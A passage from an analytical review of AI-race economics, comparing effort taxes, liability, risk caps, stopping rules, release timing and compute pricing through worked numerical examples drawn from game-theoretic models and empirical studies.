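A government might avoid estimating the risk by making developers pay for the damage after it happens. In the running example with *p* at 5%, a fine of 5.5 times the prize on a winner that causes a catastrophe would slow the firms as much as the 41% tax. But if a firm can pay only as much as the prize, its expected fine is 0.05 times the prize instead of the 0.27 needed. A firm that thinks the risk is zero ignores the fine and stays at a success rate of 0.70.

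*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies what happens when a developer and society disagree about the risks of AI. Its model has one developer and no race. The developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users first, and the test may reveal how much harm the system does to people who don't use it. If the developer and society agree about the risks, a tax equal to the actual harm leads the developer to test and release as a planner would. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay too little tax and releases too much.

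The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, and correct the amount for the developer's optimism. But it cannot observe what the developer believes, and a developer that knew how the tax worked would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues then looked for the best tax per user when developers' beliefs are private. After the test, the only decision left is whether to release the system. If releasing it would do more harm than good, the regulator sets the tax equal to the full price of the product, and even the most optimistic developer withdraws it. Likewise, in the running example, a charge equal to the expected prize stops the race whatever the size of the loss.

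Before the test, the regulator wants some use of the system but not too much. A single tax cannot achieve this for every developer, because optimists will test on too many people and pessimists on too few. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore preferred to limit the number of test users and then decide whether to approve or withdraw the system. Limited liability strengthens the case for regulating in advance, since a developer ignores any damage beyond what it can be made to pay.

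An effort tax depends less than a fine on whether firms believe in the danger, because they pay it during the race either way. If both firms in the running example thought the risk was zero, the 41% tax would still lower their success rate to 0.50, close to the planner's 0.48. The regulator's estimate of the risk matters much more than the firms' estimates.

A government can also limit the hazard directly. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the catastrophe risk that each leading company may create in a month, for example at 1%, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, examines such caps. A tax sets the price of speed but leaves the hazard uncertain. With a cap, the uncertainty is instead about how long the delay will last. A government that promised both a cap and a deadline would need to know the least that safety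 research could achieve by that deadline.

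## Does a tax still slow the race when rivals can watch and pre-empt each other?

In the running example, each firm picks one speed and keeps it until somebody wins. Nothing visible happens before the discovery, so neither firm can be ahead. In most real races, firms can see some of their rivals' progress and speed up, slow down or give up in response. A tax then changes those reactions as well as the cost of research.

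### Leaders and followers

A tiny lead can be enough to end a race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues considered two firms whose success rates rise with experience, measured as time spent on research. The race would be profitable for one firm but not for two. A firm that starts a day early always has a day more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even if its rival never leaves. The rival would then have to quit at a loss, and because it can foresee this, it quits at once.

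The follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of taking the lead. Two-stage research gives it that chance, because it might finish the first stage before its rival does. A delay in seeing a rival's progress has a similar effect, since the follower can overtake the leader before the leader notices. As the delay shrinks to nothing, a slight lead is again enough to make the follower drop out.

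In 1985, Christopher Harris and John Vickers published a model of a race in which luck plays no part and two firms take turns to pay for progress. The firm that is behind gives up once its rival is far enough ahead. But as Vickers explained, a firm that values the prize much more, or does research much more cheaply, can drive out a rival that is closer to the finish.

Vickers also solved a race with luck, of the kind he and Harris developed in a 1987 paper. Each firm must complete several stages, each of which takes a random time. With a prize of 1 and no discounting, two firms that are both one stage from the end each choose a success rate of 0.67. If one of them still has two stages to go, the leader chooses 0.38 and the follower 0.25, and the leader wins about 80% of the time. If the follower has three stages to go, the leader chooses 0.17 and the follower 0.07. The firms compete hard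 when they are level and close to the end, and ease off once one of them gets ahead.

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, added one intermediate step to Lee and Wilde's race, which the running example is based on. They proved that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both increase their effort if the follower catches up. People seem to behave this way too. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a laboratory experiment, randomly paired players worked hardest on average when tied, less when leading and least when behind.

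### One tax rate for every stage

Grossman and Shapiro did not calculate a tax, but adding a second, equally hard stage to the running example gives one. Speed costs the same in each stage as in the original race, and the social value again equals the prize. Once both firms reach the second stage, they are in the original race. Working backwards from there gives the firms' speeds in every other position, and the tax that would bring each firm to the planner's speed if the government could set a separate rate for each position.

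| Position | Success rate without tax | Planner's success rate | Effort tax needed | Success rate with a flat 75% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms in the first stage | 0.35 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.20 |
| Leader, one stage ahead | 0.47 | 0.35 | 27% | 0.29 |
| Follower, one stage behind | 0.25 | 0.08 | 203% | 0.14 |
| Both firms in the last stage | 0.70 | 0.27 | 171% | 0.41 |

The leader needs little tax because its win takes little from the follower. Without a tax, the follower's place in the race is worth only 0.05, so when the leader wins, the follower's loss is about an eighth of the leader's gain. The follower needs a larger tax because catching up lowers the value of the leader's place from 0.53 to 0.30, a loss equal to about nine tenths of the follower's gain.

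Any single rate is therefore wrong most of the time. The best one, about 75%, recovers 88% of the waste, although it makes the leader too slow and leaves the follower, and two firms tied in the final stage, too fast. A rate chosen from the wrong stage recovers less. Applying the 171% rate from the original race throughout would recover only about half of the waste, because early research would become much too slow.

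A tax can also push the follower out of the race. Suppose keeping a laboratory open costs an extra 0.02 a year, or 2 million dollars, whatever its speed. Without a tax, the follower stays in, but with a 75% tax on all research spending, it quits as soon as its rival takes the lead. A planner would close the follower's laboratory then too, so its exit does no harm. But the leader now has no rival to take anything from, and the tax slows it to 0.31, below the 0.40 a planner would choose.

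Separate tax rates for each position would be hard to defend in practice. The follower's rate is more than seven times the leader's, so the tax would protect whichever firm was ahead. The government would also have to know who was ahead, and a firm could lower its tax by exaggerating its progress.

The pattern depends on whether a firm's past research helps it succeed now. In staged races, nothing a firm learned earlier in a stage helps it finish that stage. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) let a firm's success rate depend on everything it has learned so far as well as on its current effort. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can then ease off, and the follower often outspends it. In several of his examples, total spending is highest when the firms are unequal. The follower spends less at first only when extra knowledge brings increasing returns, and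 even then it spends more later. Doraszelski's real-world example is Celera Genomics, which challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project as the underdog in 1998 and completed a draft of the genome in 2000. A regulator who copied the rates in the table could therefore tax the wrong firm more heavily, which is a further argument for a single rate.

### Deciding when to stop

These races all end with a discovery, but developers who fear a catastrophe also have to decide when to stop. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when firms with that preference would actually stop.

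Two firms start at the same technology level and advance at the same fixed speed, so a firm's level is the time it has spent developing. Either can stop permanently at any moment, and the other sees it immediately. A firm's profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, there is a catastrophe hazard that depends on the level of the more advanced firm. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the hazard ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

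Suppose a firm earns 100 million dollars a year, and another year of development would raise that to 120 million. Its proportional gain is 20% a year. If the hazard is 12% a year, the firm carries on, because it adds to all its future profits at a rate of 20% while risking them at a rate of 12%. It stops when the hazard reaches 20%. In symbols, if profit is π and technology is *t*, a firm whose rival has already stopped will stop as soon as

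(dπ/d*t*)/π ≤ λ(*t*),

where λ(*t*) is the hazard. The discount rate does not appear, because the gain and the risk both apply to the same stream of future profits.

Fudenberg and Koh derive their upper bound on the technology by applying this rule to two firms that are exactly level. The bound is the first date at which each firm would stop if its rival did. Because each firm can see the other stop, either can end the race at that date by stopping. Neither has a reason to go further, and in every equilibrium both have stopped by then.

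The lower bound is the date at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival never advanced.

In one of their examples, two firms compete for shares of a market, and the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. The proportional gain is 80% a year when the firms are level. The hazard reaches that level after about 3.5 years, which is the upper bound on the length of the race. Against a rival stuck at the start, the gain falls to meet the hazard after 1.9 years, when both are about 43% a year. Rivalry can therefore add more than a year and a half of increasingly dangerous development, but it cannot keep the race going indefinitely.

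### Which taxes bring the stop forward?

Fudenberg and Koh do not study taxes, but their stopping rule lets us work out what several taxes would do. A flat tax on profit, even at 90%, would not change when a firm stops development. With a 30% tax, the firm above earns 70 million instead of 100 million, and another year of development would raise that to 84 million. The proportional gain is still 20%, so the firm stops on the same date.

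A fixed yearly fee, owed whether or not the firm is still developing, makes matters worse. If the fee is 50 million, the firm keeps 50 million now or 70 million after another year. Waiting then raises its payoff by 40% instead of 20%, so it accepts twice the hazard.

What works is a tax rate that rises with the firm's own technology. Suppose profit grows at 20% a year with a firm's own progress and shrinks at 10% a year with its rival's. The hazard starts at 1% a year and grows at a rate of 50% a year. The two bounds then coincide, and without a tax both firms stop after six years, when the hazard reaches 20%. If the share of profit a firm keeps falls at a rate θ as its technology advances, its proportional gain is 20% minus θ, and it stops at

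*t* = ln((0.20 − θ)/0.01)/0.5.

| θ, the rate at which the share kept falls | Firms stop after | Tax rate when they stop | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tax, or any flat tax) | 6.0 years | any | 32% |
| 5% a year | 5.4 years | 24% | 24% |
| 10% a year | 4.6 years | 37% | 16% |
| 15% a year | 3.2 years | 38% | 8% |

The 37% tax in the third row is no heavier than many ordinary taxes on profit, yet it halves the probability of catastrophe, because going further would raise the rate on all the firms' profits. The schedule would have little effect if the firms expected the government to cut the top rate once they had gone further.

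At 10% a year, the firms stop on the date they would choose if they could agree on a common one. This equals the rate at which one firm's progress reduces the other's profit, so the tax charges each firm for the profit it takes from its rival. A government that also counted the harm to everyone else would want a steeper schedule, but never above 19%, because at that rate the firms would not start at all.

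An effort tax also works in this model if the firm pays it only while it is still developing. The firm then stops when its proportional gain falls to the hazard plus the ratio of the yearly charge to the value of its future profits. To get the result in the third row, the yearly charge would have to be 10% of that value. At a discount rate of 10%, that is all of the firm's current profit for as long as it keeps developing. A fixed charge would deter the firm less as its profits grew.

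These results assume that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a version in which the technology stays dangerous after the firms stop. A firm then faces the existing hazard whatever it does, so it considers only how much continuing would increase that hazard. A constant hazard no longer makes firms stop, even if it is severe, and adding the same amount to the hazard at every level makes the race longer, because the firms have less future to protect. A flat profit tax still has no effect, and a rising one still makes them stop earlier.

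### Slow news and distrust

Firms can stop at the upper bound only if each sees immediately that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that this news takes a random time to arrive. Until it does, the rival keeps advancing, which takes customers from the firm that stopped first and prolongs the danger.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the hazard is a constant 100% a year, so a catastrophe would arrive after one year on average. The proportional gain is only 50%, so both firms would do best to stop immediately. Yet if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other firm, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and a catastrophe is certain. With faster news, both stop eventually, though each would prefer the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh also show that, if news is fast enough, the firms go past the upper bound by an average amount at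 most roughly proportional to the delay.

The 15-year limit depends on the proportional gain, so a rising tax changes it. If the share of profit a firm keeps falls at 20% a year, the limit rises to about 32 years. The tax makes it less attractive to race forever, so news can be slower before endless racing becomes a possible outcome.

Distrust is harder to deal with. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may never stop, whatever the consequences. In the same example, where news takes two years on average to arrive, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational.

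| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| Between about 9% and 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, or may never stop |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms may still race forever, but the probability falls quickly as trust rises |

Ruin is certain here only if distrust is extreme, because the hazard is so high that a firm has little to gain by continuing. If the hazard were lower, avoiding certain ruin would require more trust.

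Faster news does not always help. A firm that plans to stop together with its rival on an agreed date can instead keep going until it sees that the rival has stopped. Faster news shortens that wait, which makes this option more attractive. When the chance that the rival is rational is about 8%, stopping together is possible if news takes more than about 2.3 years. If news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, neither firm stops. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

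A tax cannot influence a rival that ignores its own profits, but it does affect a firm deciding whether to trust that rival. The 20% schedule lowers the thresholds in the table from about 9% and 17% to about 4% and 8%. Racing against a reckless rival is less profitable after the tax, so a rational firm gives up less by stopping alone.

In the sequel, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart, safety improves on its own at a steady pace, and the danger comes from being ahead of safety. The firms race if the hazard is low and keep pace with safety, without any government action, if it is high. In between, either can happen. Restraint is harder when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Suppose safety improves at half the firms' top speed, profits grow and shrink as in the tax example, and being ahead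 of safety carries a constant hazard. Keeping pace is then better for both firms than racing if the hazard is above 5% a year. A tax with θ at 5% would lower that threshold to 2.5%. This helps only if the firms can settle on the better outcome, which the tax does not guarantee.

### Releasing first

A developer that has built a system must also decide when to release it. Waiting gives time for testing, but the first to release may win customers who stay. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), which is marked preliminary and incomplete, models this choice as a pre-emption game.

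In Qi's example, the first of two developers to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. Quality improves with development time, quickly at first, and the harm from a release falls as quality rises. The discount rate is 10% per unit of time, taken here to be a year. A firm with no rival would wait 2.4 years. With a rival, both release after 0.38 years, while the best date for society is 2.64 years. A tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78 years and closes 54% of the gap in welfare. Qi concludes that such a tax needs to be paired with a minimum quality standard, because it corrects for the harm but leaves the advantage of releasing first.

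Two details of this analysis are wrong. First, both firms releasing at 0.38 years is not an equilibrium. Half the market for a poor product would be worth 0.15 to each firm, but either could let its rival go first, release at 2.4 years and get 30% of the market for a much better product, which is worth 0.21. More likely, one firm would release at 0.38 years and the other at 2.4. Second, Qi states that a taxed firm with no rival would choose the best date for society, but in the example it would choose 2.54 years instead of 2.64. Neither correction changes the verdict on the tax much. If one firm leads and the other follows, society does much better without a tax than Qi reports, but the tax still closes about 54% of the remaining gap.

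Qi's model gives less support than it seems to for the conclusion that a tax needs a standard. In the model, a standard reaches the best outcome without a tax, and a tax alone could do far better if it covered business stealing as well as harm. If the government took four sevenths of the first firm's revenue on top of the harm tax, being first would bring in 30% of the market, the same as being second, and neither firm would gain by releasing early. Qi shows that a tax on harm alone is too small, as it was in Gan's race.

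A compulsory waiting period does worse than either instrument if developers have to freeze the system while they wait, because they declare it finished sooner to keep their place in the queue. In Qi's example, a wait of 0.19 years leaves the release date at 0.38 years but halves the time spent on development. Qi points out that the delay would raise quality if developers could keep improving the system during the wait.

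### A price or a cap?

A quality standard and a limit on speed fix a quantity, while a tax sets a price and lets firms choose the quantity. Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). They would give the same result if the government knew everything, but they differ when it does not know how much firms have to gain or lose by changing what they do.

Suppose the government can measure the speed of research. It expects that at a speed of 5, going slightly faster would gain firms $50 million per unit of speed and harm others by the same amount. The firms' gain from each extra unit falls by $10 million as speed rises by one unit. That gain may be $20 million higher or lower than the government expects, and only the firms know which. The government can either tax speed at $50 million per unit or cap it at 5.

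Under the tax, firms move at speed 7 if their gain is higher than expected and at speed 3 if it is lower. Under the cap, they move at speed 5 either way. The better policy depends on how steeply the harm from extra speed rises.

| Rise in the harm from extra speed, per unit of speed | Best speed | Loss with the tax (millions) | Loss with the cap (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.3 or 6.7 | 0.7 | 16.7 |
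| 10 million | 4 or 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 million | 4.7 or 5.3 | 83.3 | 3.3 |

A tax is better than a cap if the harm rises slowly with speed, because firms that gain more from speed should go faster. If the harm rises steeply, the best speed hardly depends on what firms gain, and a tax lets them stray too far from it. Weitzman's general result is that a price is better than a cap when firms' gains change faster with quantity than the harm does, and worse when the harm changes faster.

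A tax is preferable to a cap in the races where overspending was the only possible problem, because an error in the rate did little harm there. The same is true of Qi's example, where releasing a quarter too early or too late would lose society at most about 4% of the best possible outcome. If a technology became dangerous suddenly at some level of capability, a cap just below that level would be much safer than a tax that might let firms cross it. Gan's race also favours a cap, because at the planner's speed small changes in research greatly shift the finishing date. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a cap that a government can enforce would also bind the reckless rival that no tax would stop, so the other firm would have less to fear from stopping.

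Supporters of a tax can reply that setting a cap requires the same information. To choose a speed of 5, the government must estimate both the firms' gain and the harm, as it must to choose a charge of 50 million. In the stopping game, it must also estimate profits to set a cap on technology. If profits grow at 25% a year instead of the 20% the government assumed, the stopping date the firms would agree on is 5.4 years. A cap at 4.6 years would stop them too soon, but the tax schedule with θ at 10% would let them continue to 5.4 years, because the firms know their own profits and respond to them.

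The choice between a tax and a cap also matters less if the main uncertainty is about the danger itself. Suppose the government is right about the firms' gains, but each extra unit of speed does 20 million more harm than it thinks. Firms then go at a speed of 5 under either policy, so both policies are wrong by the same amount. A cap protects against mistakes about how firms will respond, but a government that has badly underestimated the risk of catastrophe will set its cap too high, just as it would set a tax too low.

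## Does taxing total effort make research more careful?

In most of the race models discussed so far, firms choose only how fast to go or when to stop. The labs in Gan's model also do safety research, but they always give it 5% of their computing power. Real developers can change that share. They can use the same engineers and chips to make a system more capable or to test it for dangerous behaviour, and a tax on all research makes both more expensive.

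### Rushed work in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these scores to study whether competition makes scientists careless. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that keeps improving its work risks losing the race. More promising proteins should attract more rivals, so we would expect teams to rush those most.

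Hill and Stein measured a protein's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure in the first three years. They used only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. The measure is rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rank. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

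Two teams were racing at a late stage on about 10% of the promising proteins, compared with 6% of the others. Teams finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, on projects that otherwise took 1.8 years from X-ray data to deposit, but the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

When Hill and Stein allowed for protein size, the quality gap shrank by only a tenth. Large proteins are usually harder to solve, so this is some evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so it does not arise just because careless scientists choose promising proteins.

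Their best comparison is with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures. Quality was lower on more promising proteins for these groups too, but the drop was less than half as large as for other teams. If difficulty explained the whole drop, it should have been equally large for both. The structural genomics groups also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other teams spent less time on them. The gap between the two drops implies that competition lowers quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate, since the publicly funded groups may race a little too.

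They also ran a survey experiment, which 309 structural biologists completed. Some read that a rival was probably working on the same project, and others read that nobody was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index covering six kinds of check. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the planned time in every field.

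Later teams eventually recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but this usually meant growing a new crystal and restarting the experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Carelessness was this expensive even though a second team could redo the work, which nobody could do after an AI catastrophe.

Promising proteins attracted slightly larger teams and hastier work, so more effort went together with less care. A tax on research costs might help by keeping some rivals out. But a team that took 17 months would pay it for six months longer than a team of the same size that rushed through in 11.

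### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of people to play companies in a race. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they tied.

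Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything. That chance was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always chose unsafe, depending on the version of the game. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. A player who always chose unsafe against a safe rival could expect 109, 49 or 12 units in the three versions. Against a safe rival, always choosing unsafe therefore had lower expected earnings than always choosing safe in the 60% and 90% versions, yet people often chose unsafe in all three.

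The experiment confirmed neither of its preregistered hypotheses. People chose unsafe about as often at 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. When the race was level and a player had just chosen safe, the player's odds of choosing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe rather than safe.

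The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. When the player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate was that leaders were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The experiment suggests that falling behind can lead to unsafe choices, but it needs repeating with that as the registered hypothesis.

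The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, so the game has no shared catastrophe. The results are still a mild warning about taxes, because making carelessness much worse for the careless player had no measurable effect between the two riskier versions. But a tax is a certain cost, and people may respond to it differently from a chance of losing everything.

### Quick projects and careful ones

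Patent race models can also let firms choose between projects. In *The Direction of Innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) identified two reasons why competing firms choose the wrong ones: firms race towards easy projects, and they do not collect the full value of what they invent.

Suppose two firms each have one research team that costs 5 million dollars a year. A quick method has a success rate of 1.5 a year and leads to a product worth 70 million to the winner. A careful method has a success rate of 0.5 and leads to a product worth 100 million. The first success by either method ends the race, and the discount rate is again 10%. The table shows what the race is worth to a firm, in millions of dollars.

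| The firm's method | Rival uses the careful method | Rival uses the quick method |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40.9 | 21.4 |
| Quick | 47.6 | 32.3 |

Each firm does better with the quick method whatever its rival does, so both use it and each ends up with 32.3 million instead of the 40.9 million it would get if both were careful. A firm with no rival would choose the careful method, because it would be worth 75 million and the quick one 62.5 million.

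A tax on research effort makes the problem slightly worse. At a rate of 100%, each team costs 10 million a year for as long as the race lasts, and the race lasts longer if the firms are careful. A firm with a careful rival then gains 8.9 million by switching to the quick method, up from 6.7 million without the tax. At tax rates above 240%, even a firm with no rival would choose the quick method.

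A charge on the quick method alone would work. To keep a firm careful, the charge has to be about 14 million a year if the firm expects its rival to be careful, and about 34 million if it expects its rival to be quick. To calculate either figure, the government has to know the speed and value of the careful method, which nobody uses in the untaxed race. Bryan and Lemus showed more generally that a policy must depend on the properties of inventions that nobody would make without it if it is to lead firms to the right projects.

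Hopenhayn and Squintani find that too many researchers crowd into the most rewarding problems. If the total number of researchers is fixed, a tax on total effort does not correct this, because an equal charge for each researcher makes every problem less attractive by the same amount. The tax therefore gives researchers no reason to move to neglected problems, which may include safety.

### How a lead buys safety

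Much of the theory on careless AI races starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could develop AI without precautions, and chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The team that is then fastest wins, and its level of safety is the chance that no disaster follows. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a team may prefer a rival's safe victory to a disaster. Enmity is how strongly a team prefers its own victory to a rival's.

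Suppose complete safety reduces a team's speed by one unit, the leading team is 0.3 units ahead, and the teams know each other's capabilities. Each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.5. It would do so, because winning would be worth almost 0.5 to it and losing only 0.4 (half of 0.8). At a level of 0.6, the leader is secure, because the runner-up would have to go below 0.3 to win and can get 0.3 by losing. If the teams placed no value on a rival's victory, the leader would be secure only at a level of 0.3 or below.

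The model has no tax, and capabilities are fixed. But if a tax on all research reduced every team's capability by a third, while a given level of safety slowed teams as much as before, the lead would shrink from 0.3 to 0.2. The leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 60%. The tax would slow everyone but make the winner less careful, because with a smaller lead, the leader can give up less speed for precautions and stay ahead.

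Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams or telling them more about each other's capabilities can increase the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's sequel, by contrast, hidden capabilities made restraint harder because they delayed a firm's response to its rival. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond later, so knowing that a rival is close behind only makes the leader less careful.

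### The number of firms and the size of their budgets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the most direct analysis of a tax on total resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays the AGI's arrival.

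If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, each firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI, but they all keep racing. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

A variant of the running example shows why the critical number matters for a tax. Suppose each firm has a fixed research budget. A firm that spends it all on speed has a success rate of 1 a year, and one that spends half on speed has a rate of 0.5. The chance that a firm's discovery causes a catastrophe is half the square of the share of its research that goes to speed, so it is 50% for a firm that ignores safety and 12.5% for one that splits its research evenly between speed and safety. The prize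 is 1 and the discount rate is 10%. If there is a catastrophe, the prize is destroyed and every firm loses a further 2.

A 100% tax on all research halves the amount of research a firm with a fixed budget can buy. The table gives the chance that the discovery causes a catastrophe under no tax, under that tax, and under a 100% tax on speed alone. The second column shows the discovery's value to the average firm before any tax, adjusted for the danger.

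| Firms | Value of the discovery to the average firm | Risk with no tax | Risk with a tax on all research | Risk with a tax on speed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 3.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 10 | −0.17 | 13.0% | 12.9% | 9.4% |

Here the tax on all research raises the risk when there are fewer than four firms, the critical number, and lowers it when there are more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the same reversal in their model. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

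A firm that favors speed over safety is more likely to end the race at once, but with a riskier discovery. When there are few firms, each expects to gain from the discovery, so staying in the race is valuable and the firm is willing to wait for a safer success. Cutting its research delays that gain and makes staying in the race less valuable, so the firm is less willing to wait. If a firm with no rival kept the same balance between speed and safety, its average wait would rise from 3.6 years to 7.2. It therefore raises the share of its research devoted to speed from 28% to 33%.

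With ten firms, being in the race has a negative expected value. The winner expects to gain 0.61 and each loser expects to lose 0.26, so every firm would prefer that the discovery never happened, but each would much rather win than lose. Cutting everyone's research postpones the expected loss, which makes staying in the race less bad and firms slightly less eager to end it with a dangerous discovery.

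But the benefit is small. Even a tax that cut the research of all ten firms by 90% would lower the risk only from 13.0% to 12.6%. It would mainly cause delay, raising the expected wait from less than three months to two years. The number of firms matters much more. If the ten merged into one firm with their combined budget, the risk would be about 1%.

This is why Dziuda said that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so they can pay for both safety and progress. The model also gives a reason for public AI projects that put safety first and for commitments by individual firms to go slowly, because rivals respond by slowing down too. But a merger of AI developers could raise prices and remove useful competition, which would count against it.

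The effect of extra firms is also less certain than the table suggests. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that additional players make everyone less reckless, and that the danger comes from having at least two competitors. Only the most reckless player determines how far the race can go, so a tax would have to change that player's decision. A government that wants fewer AI developers for safety reasons should therefore know which model is closer to the truth.

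### The price of computing power

A developer whose budget isn't fixed can respond to a tax by buying less of everything. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* using the price of computing power, which developers need for both performance and safety. In their model, each developer's chance of winning a fixed prize equals its share of total performance. Any developer can cause a disaster, which destroys the prize and harms all the developers.

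If a developer uses *m* units of computing power for performance and *s* units for safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

*s*^α / *m*^(θβ).

Here α measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, and β measures how quickly performance does. θ measures how much harder better systems are to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer does more safety work.

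Doubling both uses of computing power multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is greater than α/β, this multiplier is less than 1, so growth makes the system more dangerous even when safety spending grows at the same rate. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of values and found that a higher price of computing power makes identical developers safer exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

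In a version with two developers, let α and β both be 0.5, so that the dividing line is at θ = 1, and let a disaster cost each developer as much as the prize is worth. Suppose each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster before any tax. A tax of 100% doubles the price of the computing power it covers. Solving the model again for each policy gives these chances that at least one developer causes a disaster:

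| Policy | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 100% tax on all computing power | 10.9% | 9.0% |
| 100% tax on computing power for performance only | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| The same tax, with half-price computing power for safety | 7.0% | 6.4% |

Whether a tax on all effort lowers the risk therefore depends on θ, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they get larger. They treat it as a case where cheaper computing power could make AI safer, but it is weak evidence about the systems that people fear most. A tax that exempts safety work lowers the risk in both columns.

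Unlike the subsidy in the last row, the subsidies that Jensen and colleagues studied make all computing power cheaper for one chosen developer, which can use it for performance or safety. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, since the developer may use it to race harder. Even the large subsidy's effect depends on the prize being fixed, because a developer that also profited from better performance would have a reason to keep improving it without rivals.

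Choosing which developer to favour is difficult too. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve makes a disaster less likely when the two developers' views are far apart, but may do harm when their views are closer. Exempting one cautious developer from a tax would raise the same problem, because it would change the developers' relative costs in the same way.

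Governments could instead target precautions directly, by taxing unsafe development or subsidizing safe development. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2021 study by The Anh Han and others, which found that both policies can reduce risk, but that only the taxes could go too far and suppress useful innovation.

### When to leave safety work untaxed

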